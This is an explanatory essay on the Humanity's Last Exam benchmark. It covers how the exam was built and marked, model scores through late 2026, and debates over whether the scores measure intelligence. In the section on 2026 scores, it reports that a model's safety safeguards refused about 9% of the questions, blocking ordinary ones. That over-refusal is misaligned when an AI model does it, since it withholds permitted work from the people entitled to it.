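# What Humanity's Last Exam scores say about machine intelligence

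## What Humanity's Last Exam is and how models have scored

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test for AI language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has 2,500 academic questions, each with one fixed answer, on subjects from category theory to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, which researches ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI, made the test with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. When they released it in January 2025, the leading models answered fewer than a tenth of the questions correctly. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. People on several sides of the debate over machine intelligence cite these scores and draw very different conclusions from them.

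### Why the organisers wanted a new test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. For several years the standard benchmark for broad academic knowledge was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. It separated models well while they still got many questions wrong. Once the leading models had all passed 90%, a model far better than its predecessor could gain only a few points, so the test no longer showed how much better it was. Researchers call this saturation.

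Models can saturate a benchmark quickly. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also released MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in 2021. In Scale AI's launch announcement for HLE, he recalled that the best model at first scored less than 10% on MATH, and that scores above 90% came three years later.

HLE was the organisers' attempt at a much harder test of the same broad kind. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, restricted it to closed-ended questions. A closed-ended question has one fixed answer, known in advance, so a marker can call any response right or wrong. "In what year did the First World War begin?" is closed-ended, unlike "Why did it begin?" The journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper a year later as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, under the names of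 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026).

### What the exam contains

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The questions span over 100 subjects. According to the *Nature* paper, 41% are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, 10% in computer science and AI, 9% in physics, 9% in the humanities and social sciences combined, 7% in chemistry and 4% in engineering. The remaining 9% are in a mixed category.

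About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The rest are "exact-match" questions, which require the model to write a short answer. Around 14% of all questions include an image alongside the text. The research group Epoch AI gives slightly lower figures in its overview of the exam, 20% for multiple choice and 10% for images, but the first figures are safer to use because they are the exam makers' own count.

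One ecology question became the exam's best-known example because Scale AI printed it in the launch announcement. It is about a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. The bone is a sesamoid, meaning that it sits inside a tendon, as the human kneecap does. It lies in the sheet of tendon where a muscle that lowers the tail attaches. The question is how many paired tendons the bone supports, and it ends with an instruction to answer with a number. Few biologists would know this offhand, but marking a response takes no knowledge of birds because the marker only has to check the number.

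Other questions have answers that can be correctly worded in several ways. Another sample question gives the letters of a Roman tombstone inscription written in Palmyrene, the Aramaic script of the ancient Syrian city of Palmyra, and asks for a translation. A program that only compared characters would mark some correct translations wrong.

### How a language model marks the answers

The organisers used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to mark the answers. They give the model being tested a question and ask it for an explanation, a final answer and its confidence between 0% and 100%. o3-mini then receives the question, the response and the correct answer. It finds the final answer in the response and decides whether it matches the correct one, allowing a small margin of error on numerical problems. The organisers instruct it not to attempt the problem itself or argue for a different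 answer.

Matching can still take some work. Phan and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer was

$$\frac{\cos(\pi/n)}{2\,(1+\cos(\pi/n))}$$

and the tested model had written

$$\frac{\cot(\pi/n)}{2\cot(\pi/2n)}.$$

The two expressions look different. The marker rewrote $\cot(\pi/n)$ as $\cos(\pi/n)/\sin(\pi/n)$ and used a half-angle identity to rewrite $\cot(\pi/2n)$ as $(1+\cos(\pi/n))/\sin(\pi/n)$. The sines then cancel, which turns the second expression into the first, so the marker accepted the answer. o3-mini got only 13.4% of the text-only questions right when it took the exam. That does not rule it out as a marker, because a marker is given the correct answer.

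The stated confidences are also used to calculate each model's calibration error, which is the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model gets half the questions right when it states 50% confidence. The early models were poorly calibrated on HLE. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a calibration error of 89%, meaning it gave wrong answers with near-total confidence most of the time. GPT-5, from 2025, had a calibration error of 50%.

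### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers offered US$500,000 in prizes to attract good questions, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Each submission had to include the answer and a detailed solution. It had to be original work or a non-trivial synthesis of published information, and a simple web search was not supposed to turn up the answer. Questions could draw on unpublished research, and some contributors based theirs on their own experiments. The organisers refused open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

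Every question then went through an automatic difficulty filter. The submission system put it to leading models of the time: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Questions without images also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-match question went forward only if all of the models got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to answer correctly, since it might have guessed. Some reposts of press coverage wrongly describe the filter as rejecting the questions that models failed.

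The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions proved too hard for the models. Both versions of the paper use the word "attempts", which is probably more accurate than "trial questions", the term in Scale AI's announcement. The organisers encouraged contributors to revise a question, for example by changing the number of options, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, so the 70,000 may well include some questions more than once.

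People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields reviewed the remaining questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mostly to help its author make it clearer. This left about 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions in a second round. Reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. They concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines, so the correctness of many answers depended largely on the person who wrote them. As a partial check before release, the organisers had students from leading American universities work through two samples of 200 questions each, and removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault found in the first sample.

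The public exam had 3,000 questions at launch, according to Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the page that hosts the makers' leaderboard, gives the number before the later cuts as 2,700, and the makers have not explained the difference. The organisers then cleaned the exam in two rounds. In the first, which ran until 21 March 2025, they paid members of the public to report serious errors. In the second, they looked for questions that a search engine could answer. They compared models with and without web search, and where a model succeeded only with search, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. The organisers replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025. Models scored about the same on the new version as on the old. The organisers keep a further set of questions private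 so that they can test whether a model has merely adapted to the public ones.

### The scores so far

The first scores were very low, partly because the filter had already removed questions that models of that generation could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 8.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that cannot process images, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues still thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in August 2025, and the exam's website lists 38.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November.

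The companies that built the models reported most of the high scores of 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to a page of notes on the model's documentation, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, it scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a difference of almost eight points. With tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code, and could work through up to three million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to reach an answer. Anthropic also used its own Claude Opus 4.6 to mark the answers instead of o3-mini. Scale Labs cautions that changing the marker or prompt can shift results slightly in borderline cases.

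Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, a software vendor's review based on Anthropic's published figures, gives it 59.0% without tools. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured 53%, and the model refused 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had given Fable 5 safeguards against dangerous uses of biology, chemistry and hacking, and these also blocked some ordinary exam questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the model with a fallback that can pass such questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its index results for Fable 5 partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers. The refusals may explain some of the six-point gap, but probably not all of it.

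The highest score to date is 74.2% with tools, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In the table, the margins are 95% confidence intervals where the makers published them, and the dates are those of the models.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 2.7% ± 0.6 | – | *Nature* paper |
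| December 2024 | o1 | 8.0% ± 1.1 | – | *Nature* paper |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% ± 1.2 (text-only) | – | *Nature* paper |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% (text-only) | – | Phan and colleagues |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% ± 1.6 | – | *Nature* paper |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% ± 1.7 | – | *Nature* paper |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | – | The exam's website |
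| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Anthropic, in the notes on its documentation |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | – | Anthropic, via Labellerr |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% | Anthropic |

The last two rows are not directly comparable because part of the 15-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 comes from the tools. The closest like-for-like comparison for Fable 5.2 is Mythos Preview, at 64.7%. The makers' own leaderboard, on Scale Labs, avoids this problem by using the same prompt and grader for every model, and its scores are lower. After its September 2026 update, the top score was 54.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then a new entry, scored 46.1%.

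Testers have begun to move to newer versions of the exam. The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, a version that it corrects over time, and has replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Fable 5.2 also leads on HLE-Diamond, with OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November.

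## What the exam's authors say a high score would mean

HLE's organisers make a fairly modest claim for a high score. When the leading models still scored under 10%, Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, as well as cutting-edge scientific knowledge. In the same sentence they warned that it "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI with roughly the breadth and competence of human thought, though definitions differ. They repeated the sentence a year later in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version that *Nature* published, where they also cite *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks and colleagues.

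The organisers give this warning because HLE consists of structured academic problems, which they contrast with open-ended research and creative problem-solving. They call the exam a focused measure of technical knowledge and reasoning, and in *Nature* they add that it leans towards mathematics and the sciences. They still think the scores are useful, and want them to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing how fast AI is developing, what risks it poses and how to govern it.

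The organisers are cautious about very low scores too. Models get a few questions right even though the difficulty filter removed the ones they could answer, because a model can respond differently each time and sometimes guesses correctly. The organisers chose to leave such questions in, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. By that standard, the difference between GPT-4o's 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.1% means little. They never say what counts as a high score, so it is unclear from their papers whether 74.2% qualifies.

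### What "alone" concedes

The organisers say that a high score alone would not be enough to show research ability or AGI, which leaves open that it could be part of the evidence. Similarly, passing a driving theory test does not show that someone can drive, but it counts towards a licence alongside a practical test. Someone can therefore accept the organisers' statement and still think that HLE scores, taken together with other results, point towards general intelligence.

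The claim that a high score would not alone suggest research ability is, if anything, too strong when read literally. It implies that someone who knew only the score should not consider the model even slightly more likely to be capable of research. But researchers need to know their field, so a model that answers most of the questions is surely more likely to be a capable researcher than one that fails most of them.

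A high score can be evidence that a model can do research on its own and still fall well short of proof. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models can do such research, and that 90% of those models get a high score, but so do 30% of the rest. Out of 100 models, 9 would score high and have the ability, and 27 would score high without it. A high score would then raise the chance that a model can do research from 10% to 25%, which is a large increase, but the model still probably couldn't do it. The most important of these figures is the 30% of incapable models that score high, and the exam gives no way to estimate it.

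In the introduction to the *Nature* paper, the organisers write that high performance would *suggest* expert-level capabilities on closed-ended academic questions. In the discussion, they write that high accuracy would *demonstrate* expert-level performance on them. The second claim is easier to defend because the exam measures performance, whereas a capability would also have to carry over to similar questions that are not on the exam.

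The questions are described as "expert-level", but no one expert would be likely to answer them all. Contributors wrote about their own fields, and a classicist would not normally be able to answer the chemistry questions. The organisers also accepted questions on highly specific topics, such as precise historical details, trivia and local customs. A model might answer some of these from very wide reading, without an expert's training. The total score does not show how much of a model's success came from recalling such facts and how much from difficult reasoning.

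### What a closed-ended question leaves out

One of the sample questions in *Nature* is about a reaction in which heat turns a molecule with seven double bonds into endiandric acid B methyl ester. The question lists three steps. The first two are electrocyclizations, in which a chain of atoms closes into a ring, and the last is a cycloaddition, in which two parts join to make a new ring. The model has to classify each step more exactly. For example, it must give the number of electrons involved in each of the first two steps and how the ends of the chain rotate, in a prescribed notation.

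Answering the question takes a good knowledge of organic chemistry. But the person who wrote it had already chosen a reaction worth understanding, divided the reaction into steps and identified its product. A chemist trying to make the compound for the first time would have to find a route to it without knowing whether that route would work.

Other questions are closed only because their writers specify which findings to accept. One linguistics question gives the Hebrew text of a verse from the Psalms and asks for every syllable that ends in a consonant sound. The answer depends on how people pronounced the text in the Tiberian tradition, which researchers have come to understand better through medieval manuscripts. The question therefore tells the model to follow the latest research by several named scholars, including Geoffrey Khan. A model gets the mark if it applies their findings correctly,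 whereas a specialist would also have to judge whether the findings are right.

The organisers banned open-ended questions because of how they wanted to mark the exam. They note that benchmarks often use questions with short, fixed answers because these are objective and easy to score in large numbers. An open-ended question can have several good answers, and someone has to judge each one. For an exam as large and varied as HLE, that would mean finding a large panel of specialists every time a company released a new model. The ban is a practical choice and does not imply that the organisers think open-ended work matters less.

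Because only the final answer counts, a model can give a poor explanation and still get full credit. On a mathematics question, it can earn the mark without a valid proof, although proofs are a large part of what mathematicians produce.

The organisers also found it hard to keep out open-ended questions, which were among the common faults that the student auditors found in their first sample. Some of the multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. According to the organisers, some outside reviewers did not realise this and looked for sources to support an open-ended answer instead of comparing the options. A question can therefore be closed-ended, in that the marker accepts one answer, even though experts could still argue about the subject.

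### How the wording changed

The organisers take the same position on AGI and research in both versions of the paper, but they changed their claims about the exam itself.

| | Phan and colleagues | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Humanity's Last Exam* | *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* |
| Name in the text | Full name, shortened to HLE | HLE, with a note that this "originally" stood for the full name |
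| Description in the abstract | "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" | "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark" |
| Forecast | Models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 | None |
| Need for further exams | HLE may be the last academic exam that models need | No such statement |
| Other kinds of benchmark | HLE is far from the last benchmark for AI | HLE should hasten the move to more dynamic and open-ended benchmarks |
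| AGI and research | A high score would not alone suggest either | The same |

Phan and colleagues called the exam "final" when it still had 3,000 questions, and they kept the word in a revision of February 2026, after the *Nature* paper had come out, so the *Nature* wording was not a retraction. Scale AI makes a similar claim on its leaderboard page, which describes HLE as designed to be "the last academic exam of its kind for AI". The *Nature* wording and these stronger claims are both in circulation, and readers' idea of the organisers' ambitions will depend on which they see.

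*Nature* received the paper on 7 May 2025 and accepted it on 25 November. The journal states that the anonymous reviewers' reports are available. The organisers do not explain in the paper why they changed the title or dropped the claim of finality, nor do they say whether they, the reviewers or the editors wanted the changes. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity’s Last Exam in Nature*, one of the exam's contributors expressed surprise at seeing the paper in the journal and called the new title "more generic".

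The old name is easy to misread. Texas A&M University's *Don't Panic* (2026), published in February, assured readers that the name was not meant to suggest the end of human relevance, and added that the exam highlights how much knowledge remains "uniquely human". That second claim goes further than the organisers' own, because the failure of 2024's models to answer a question does not mean that only people can answer it. Nine months after *Don't Panic* was published, Claude Fable 5.2 answered almost three-quarters of the exam with tools.

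The forecast that *Nature* left out had expired by the time the paper appeared on 28 January 2026. Whether it came true depends on the test conditions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.3% in November 2025, well short of 50%. The AI company xAI had announced a score slightly above 50% for its Grok 4 Heavy that July, but it had given the model tools and left out the questions with images. Phan and colleagues did not specify whether tools would count. On the full exam without tools, the forecast was slightly too early, as Claude Mythos Preview had passed 50% by April 2026. Phan and colleagues had also called the result only plausible, which is weaker than predicting it.

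### Could it be the last exam of its kind?

Phan and colleagues called Humanity's Last Exam final only among closed-ended academic tests with broad subject coverage. A harder test in a single subject, such as FrontierMath, which covers only advanced mathematics, would not prove them wrong. Neither would a benchmark built from people's paid work.

There is a good case that nobody could make a much harder exam of this kind. A closed-ended question needs an answer that someone already knows, and the HLE questions that draw on unpublished research are close to the limit of what anyone knows. A question beyond that limit would be a research problem, because the marker would have no known answer to check responses against.

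Checking the answers becomes difficult well before that point. The organisers acknowledge that outside reviewers often struggle to verify answers based on a contributor's own experiments. In several cases, one reviewer found something essential that was not obvious to the others, such as a paper from decades earlier. The organisers therefore recommend having several reviewers for each question and letting its author reply. A harder exam would need more of this review, and fewer people would be able to do it.

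The exam might also not stay useful for long. In 22 months, models went from failing more than nine-tenths of HLE to answering most of it with the help of tools. Hendrycks seems to have expected models to close the gap with experts eventually. In Scale AI's launch announcement, he said that models still could not answer some expert closed-ended questions and added, "We will see how long that lasts."

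Some of the organisers have since worked on other kinds of tests. The *Nature* paper cites TextQuests, a 2025 benchmark led by Phan that has models play text-based video games. It also cites the Remote Labor Index, led by Mantas Mazeika, another organiser, which measures how far AI can automate remote work. Both are closer than the exam to the dynamic, open-ended benchmarks that the organisers call for in *Nature*.

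But the organisers have kept working on new exams, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models would need no further academic exam. After the release, they reopened the submission platform because researchers still wanted to contribute. They used the thousands of new submissions to build a second private set, which they describe as similar to the original in difficulty and quality. They also announced HLE-Rolling to give researchers something to move to once models had got as far as they could on the original. HLE-Diamond followed in 2026.

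The organisers could reply that all of these are editions of HLE and not new exams. The word "final" would then be defensible but would mean very little, because an exam never needs a successor under another name if its makers can keep replacing easy questions with harder ones.

The difficulty filter is another reason for doubt, because it measured difficulty only against the models of 2024. Anyone could repeat the procedure with 2026 models. Fewer questions would get through, and more of them would probably be obscure or have a wrong answer on file, since even a perfect model is marked wrong when the recorded answer is wrong. The new exam would be worse in those respects but still harder for current models.

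The claim that HLE is the last exam of its kind looks false if taken literally, because its makers are still adding questions. It is more convincing to make the weaker claim that each further exam of this kind will take more work to write and check, and will reveal less about the open-ended abilities that HLE leaves out. That is reason enough for the organisers to want different kinds of test, even if people go on writing academic exams for AI.

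## Why critics say the scores do not measure intelligence

HLE's organisers say a high score alone would not show general intelligence. Some critics go further and say the scores do not measure intelligence at all. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argued this in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), an article for the news site The Conversation published in the same week as the *Nature* paper. They were answering commentators who thought benchmarks like HLE showed a path to AGI or superintelligence.

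### Learning for an exam

Riemer and Peter's main example is the bar exam. We can reasonably expect a student who does well on it to be a competent lawyer, because someone who passes has acquired knowledge and reasoning skills that legal practice needs. When a language model does well, they argue, we learn only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. It might still be unable to counsel a nervous client or exercise judgement in an ambiguous case. They call it a category error to conclude from a high score that a machine has become more human-like, and compare this to thinking that a calculator understands mathematics because it solves equations faster than people do.

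Riemer and Peter also explain how a model could score well without understanding. To top the leaderboards, developers optimise their models for the benchmarks, which Riemer and Peter liken to cramming. Unlike a person who studies for a test, they argue, a model gets better at the test without coming to understand the subject. The best HLE score had by then risen from 8% to 38.3% in a year, which in their view meant only that models had improved at the kinds of questions the exam contains.

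The article switches between two different claims, "better at the test" and "better at the kinds of questions the exam contains". Memorising the 2,500 public questions would make a model better at the test and nothing else. A model that had improved at questions of that kind could answer new graduate-level questions in mathematics, chemistry and dozens of other subjects, which would be a substantial ability whether or not we call it intelligence. Researchers have to test the models on unseen questions to find out which happened.

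The bar exam doesn't directly test whether a person can counsel a nervous client. We expect new lawyers to manage it because people have usually had decades of practice at talking to each other by the time they qualify. Exams for people depend on background facts like this one, which may not hold for a language model. I think this is the best point in the article's favour. It also explains why the calculator example works, since a person who solves equations quickly usually understands them and a calculator doesn't. But a calculator can do only one kind of thing, so the example shows only that one skill can exist without understanding. That is weaker than showing that a system can answer expert questions in 100 subjects without understanding.

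Riemer and Peter end by advising readers to build their own tests from the work they need done. This is sensible, but it assumes that results on some tests predict how a model will perform elsewhere. If so, drawing conclusions from test results cannot be a category error in itself, and the question is which conclusions the evidence supports. They also point to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real work products such as project documents and data analyses, but developers could optimise for that as well.

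The article quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, who teaches at Arizona State University and is a former head of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He says that humanity's essence "isn't captured by a static test" and lies in our ability to evolve and to take on "previously unimaginable questions". No exam could test this in anyone, because an examiner has to imagine a question before asking it. Most people never tackle a previously unimaginable question on their own, and we don't think them unintelligent for that. Kambhampati's remark is a good reason not to treat HLE as a test of what makes us human. To find out whether machines can take on new questions, we have to look at research results rather than exam scores.

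Riemer and Peter also contrast models with people, who have bodies, needs and goals, and who learn continuously from experience. They write that human intelligence comes before language, whereas a language model's intelligence *is* language, with "nothing underneath". They say that even HLE's creators acknowledge "this limitation", and quote the creators' sentence about research and AGI. But that sentence is about what a high score would show, and the creators don't claim in it that models lack anything beneath language.

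### The argument step by step

Psychologists have a term for what is at issue. Construct validity, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it, is whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. With its help, the critics' argument can take this form:

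1. A higher score is evidence of greater intelligence only if those who score higher also tend to have more of the wider ability.
2. Exams meet this condition for people, because the study that raises a person's score also builds understanding that the person can use elsewhere.
3. The training that raises a model's HLE score does not build such understanding.
4. So a rise in HLE scores is not evidence that models have become more intelligent.

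The opening statement is about what counts as evidence, and no experiment could refute it. The claims about how people and models learn are empirical. The conclusion does not depend on the claim about people, which is there mainly to explain why we are tempted to read a model's score as we would a person's.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) notes that human reasoning tests have critics, but that evidence suggests they do give a meaningful measure of reasoning. Riemer and Peter offer no experiment on models. They point to the rising scores, but scores would rise whether models were being trained for the test or becoming more capable.

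The critics' argument would be much harder to answer if they claimed only that nobody has shown that the training behind higher HLE scores builds wider understanding, so we cannot tell from the scores alone whether models are becoming more intelligent. The burden of proof would then fall on anyone who reads the scores as a measure of intelligence. The organisers themselves say something close to this weaker claim.

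HLE is in a weaker position here than the bar exam, which has a history with human candidates. The *Nature* paper gives scores only for models, and there is no record of high-scoring people who went on to do good research, because almost no one could score highly across so many fields.

*Measuring what Matters* lists several kinds of validity, and HLE does better on some than on others. It does well on face validity, which is whether a test looks right at first sight, because a set of very hard questions from professors looks like a test of intelligence. It does less well on content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of what the test is meant to measure. HLE covers academic knowledge broadly, with a lean towards mathematics, but it hardly tests planning, conversation or practical judgement. Riemer and Peter add that it is almost no help in choosing the best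 model for writing, project management or customer service.

Other kinds of validity depend on correlations. Scores should correlate with results on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) but not with unrelated things (discriminant validity). Tools are a problem for discriminant validity because the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored higher with them than without. Criterion validity usually means that scores predict results outside the test, which can only be checked by comparing them with performance on other tasks.

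Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that the field often reports benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. Kearns built a statistical model that estimates underlying capabilities from results on many benchmarks, using data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. Its estimates predicted results on benchmarks outside the original data more accurately than models based on scaling laws, which predict performance from a language model's size. This suggests that benchmark scores can contain information about wider abilities and that a set of benchmarks is a better guide than one, though the work does not validate HLE.

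### Depth, context and specialised expertise

Tung Nguyen, who teaches computer science at Texas A&M University, made a different criticism from inside the project. He wrote 73 of the public questions, the second most of any contributor. In the university's press release of February 2026, Nguyen warned that strong results on human benchmarks tempt people to think that AI is approaching human-level understanding. He said HLE is a reminder that intelligence is not just pattern recognition but is "about depth, context and specialized expertise". ScienceDaily's *Scientists built the hardest AI test ever and the results are surprising* (2026) brought the story to a wider audience in March.

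HLE tests something close to specialised expertise. If intelligence consists partly of such expertise, a model that goes from 8% to 74.2% on the exam, even with tools, has presumably gained some intelligence. Nguyen could fairly reply that depth and context matter more, and that a short answer shows little of either. But that would make HLE a poor test of intelligence as he describes it, yet he calls the exam "one of the clearest assessments of the gap between AI and human intelligence".

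It is difficult to argue both that HLE does not measure intelligence and that low scores show a gap in intelligence. If the first claim is true, a low score is no more evidence of a gap than a high score is evidence that the gap has closed. Critics could reconcile the two claims by treating the ability to answer these questions as necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. Most people would then fail to qualify as intelligent, even though being unable to classify an electrocyclization does not make a historian unintelligent.

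### What "pattern matching" would have to mean

According to the same Texas A&M University release, the exam's own paper notes that tests designed for humans do not necessarily measure intelligence, only performance on tasks made for "a very different kind of learner". SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), a reworded version of the release, also cites the paper and adds that strong results "may reflect pattern matching rather than deep understanding".

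*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* contains neither statement in its main text or methods. The organisers' warning there is the narrower one about research and AGI. They required questions that models could not answer through memorisation or simple retrieval, so they were trying to rule out one kind of pattern matching. The phrase about a different kind of learner also fits HLE badly, since the questions were written for models and kept if models failed them. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, added to the confusion by describing the project as led in part by Nguyen. The *Nature* paper names Long Phan, Alice Gatti, Ziwen Han and Nathaniel Li as its leaders.

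The criticism that models are only "pattern matching" could be right, but it is too vague to test until someone says what a pattern matcher would get wrong. Chemists also match patterns when they recognise a type of reaction, and that is considered part of their expertise.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives more precise versions of this criticism in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. One is that models may rely on "approximate retrieval", Kambhampati's term for working out an answer from similar questions and answers in the training data without having the general ability the test is meant to measure. Another is that models may use shortcuts, which are accidental features of a test that correlate with the right answers.

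Mitchell's model for investigating such things is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hooves. In 1904 an official study concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop, which Pfungst could show because the two explanations predicted different results under these conditions.

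Mitchell and Martha Lewis did something similar with language models. An earlier study had found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one type of problem, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the test-taker has to work out how *pqrs* should change. Mitchell and Lewis made new versions with a scrambled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse, as one would expect if the models had relied on familiar sequences.

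In another study, Mitchell's group examined the reasons behind correct answers. They gave o3, Claude and Gemini models puzzles from ConceptARC, in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from examples of changing grids of coloured squares and apply it to a new grid. They also asked for the rule in words. When the models produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one case, o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but still reached the correct grid by chance.

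These results support a limited version of the critics' case. The models seemed better at abstract reasoning than they were when judged by accuracy alone, but they gave the intended rule for most of their correct answers. Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When Mitchell's group gave the puzzles as images, models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid. The models in both studies are older than those with the highest HLE scores, so the studies' methods are more useful here than their percentages.

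Researchers could use the same methods on HLE. They could change the molecule in a chemistry question, or the verse in the question about Hebrew syllables, so that the same reasoning leads to a different answer. If a model's score fell sharply while specialists did as well as before, "pattern matching" would be a good description of what the model had been doing. If the score held up, critics would need to name another failure they expect, or "pattern matching" would mean little more than that the model is not a person. Specialists could also read the explanations models already give with their answers, since the automatic marker does not grade those explanations.

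### Knowledge as one part of intelligence

Katherine Collins and Joshua Tenenbaum, who study how people and machines think and have commented on HLE in *Nature*, have argued for a broader idea of what machine intelligence should be. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2024) write that we want "partners in thought", systems that are reasonable, insightful, knowledgeable, reliable and trustworthy, and that think with us. They judged that the AI systems then available sometimes met some of these criteria.

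The paper predates HLE, but its criteria are easy to apply to the exam. HLE tests how knowledgeable a model is and, on some questions, how well it reasons. It tests very little of how well a model thinks alongside someone, because the model answers alone and never has to work out what another person has misunderstood. Two of the paper's co-authors, Ilia Sucholutsky and Cedegao Zhang, also contributed to HLE, which is consistent with thinking that a good partner needs more than knowledge.

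A reliable partner should admit what it does not know, but the exam's scoring discourages this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that *Humanity's Last Exam* gives no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly, it earns a tenth of a mark on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses can therefore expect to score at least as high as one that admits ignorance, though most of us would rather work with the one that admits it. The organisers do publish calibration error, which reveals overconfidence, but it does not affect the headline score.

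Many human exams have the same fault, and none tests everything that matters in a colleague. Employers therefore also use interviews, references and trial periods, but they still look at exam results. The argument from partnership is a strong reason not to equate HLE scores with intelligence, but it does not make them worthless as a measure of knowledge.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, criticises the idea that AI could become superhuman just by finding patterns in enough text. Companies have staked unprecedented sums on this idea. Tenenbaum argues that there is far more to intelligence than language, citing young children as evidence, and Riemer and Peter would agree. But his full title adds that language will get us "pretty far" when combined with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models, which represent uncertain beliefs and revise them given new evidence. He objects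 to relying on language alone, and does not claim that machines cannot be intelligent.

Umang Bhatt, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has since questioned whether AI should be compared with people at all. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, reports that Bhatt and colleagues argue in *Science* that an old focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI and superintelligence. They want researchers to stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human. On that view, researchers should not use an HLE score, whether 3% or 74%, to judge how close AI is to human intelligence.

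### Old scores in new headlines

Much of the press coverage in early 2026 gave the impression that AI was still failing the exam almost completely. In February, ScienceBlog published *AI Scores 3% on the Hardest Test Humans Could Write*. The 3% was GPT-4o's score of 2.7%, and the newest result in the article was GPT-5's 25%, from August 2025. In March, ScienceDaily published *Scientists built the hardest AI test in history*, with a headline that continued "even the best models are failing it", and wrote in the summary that "even the most advanced systems still struggle".

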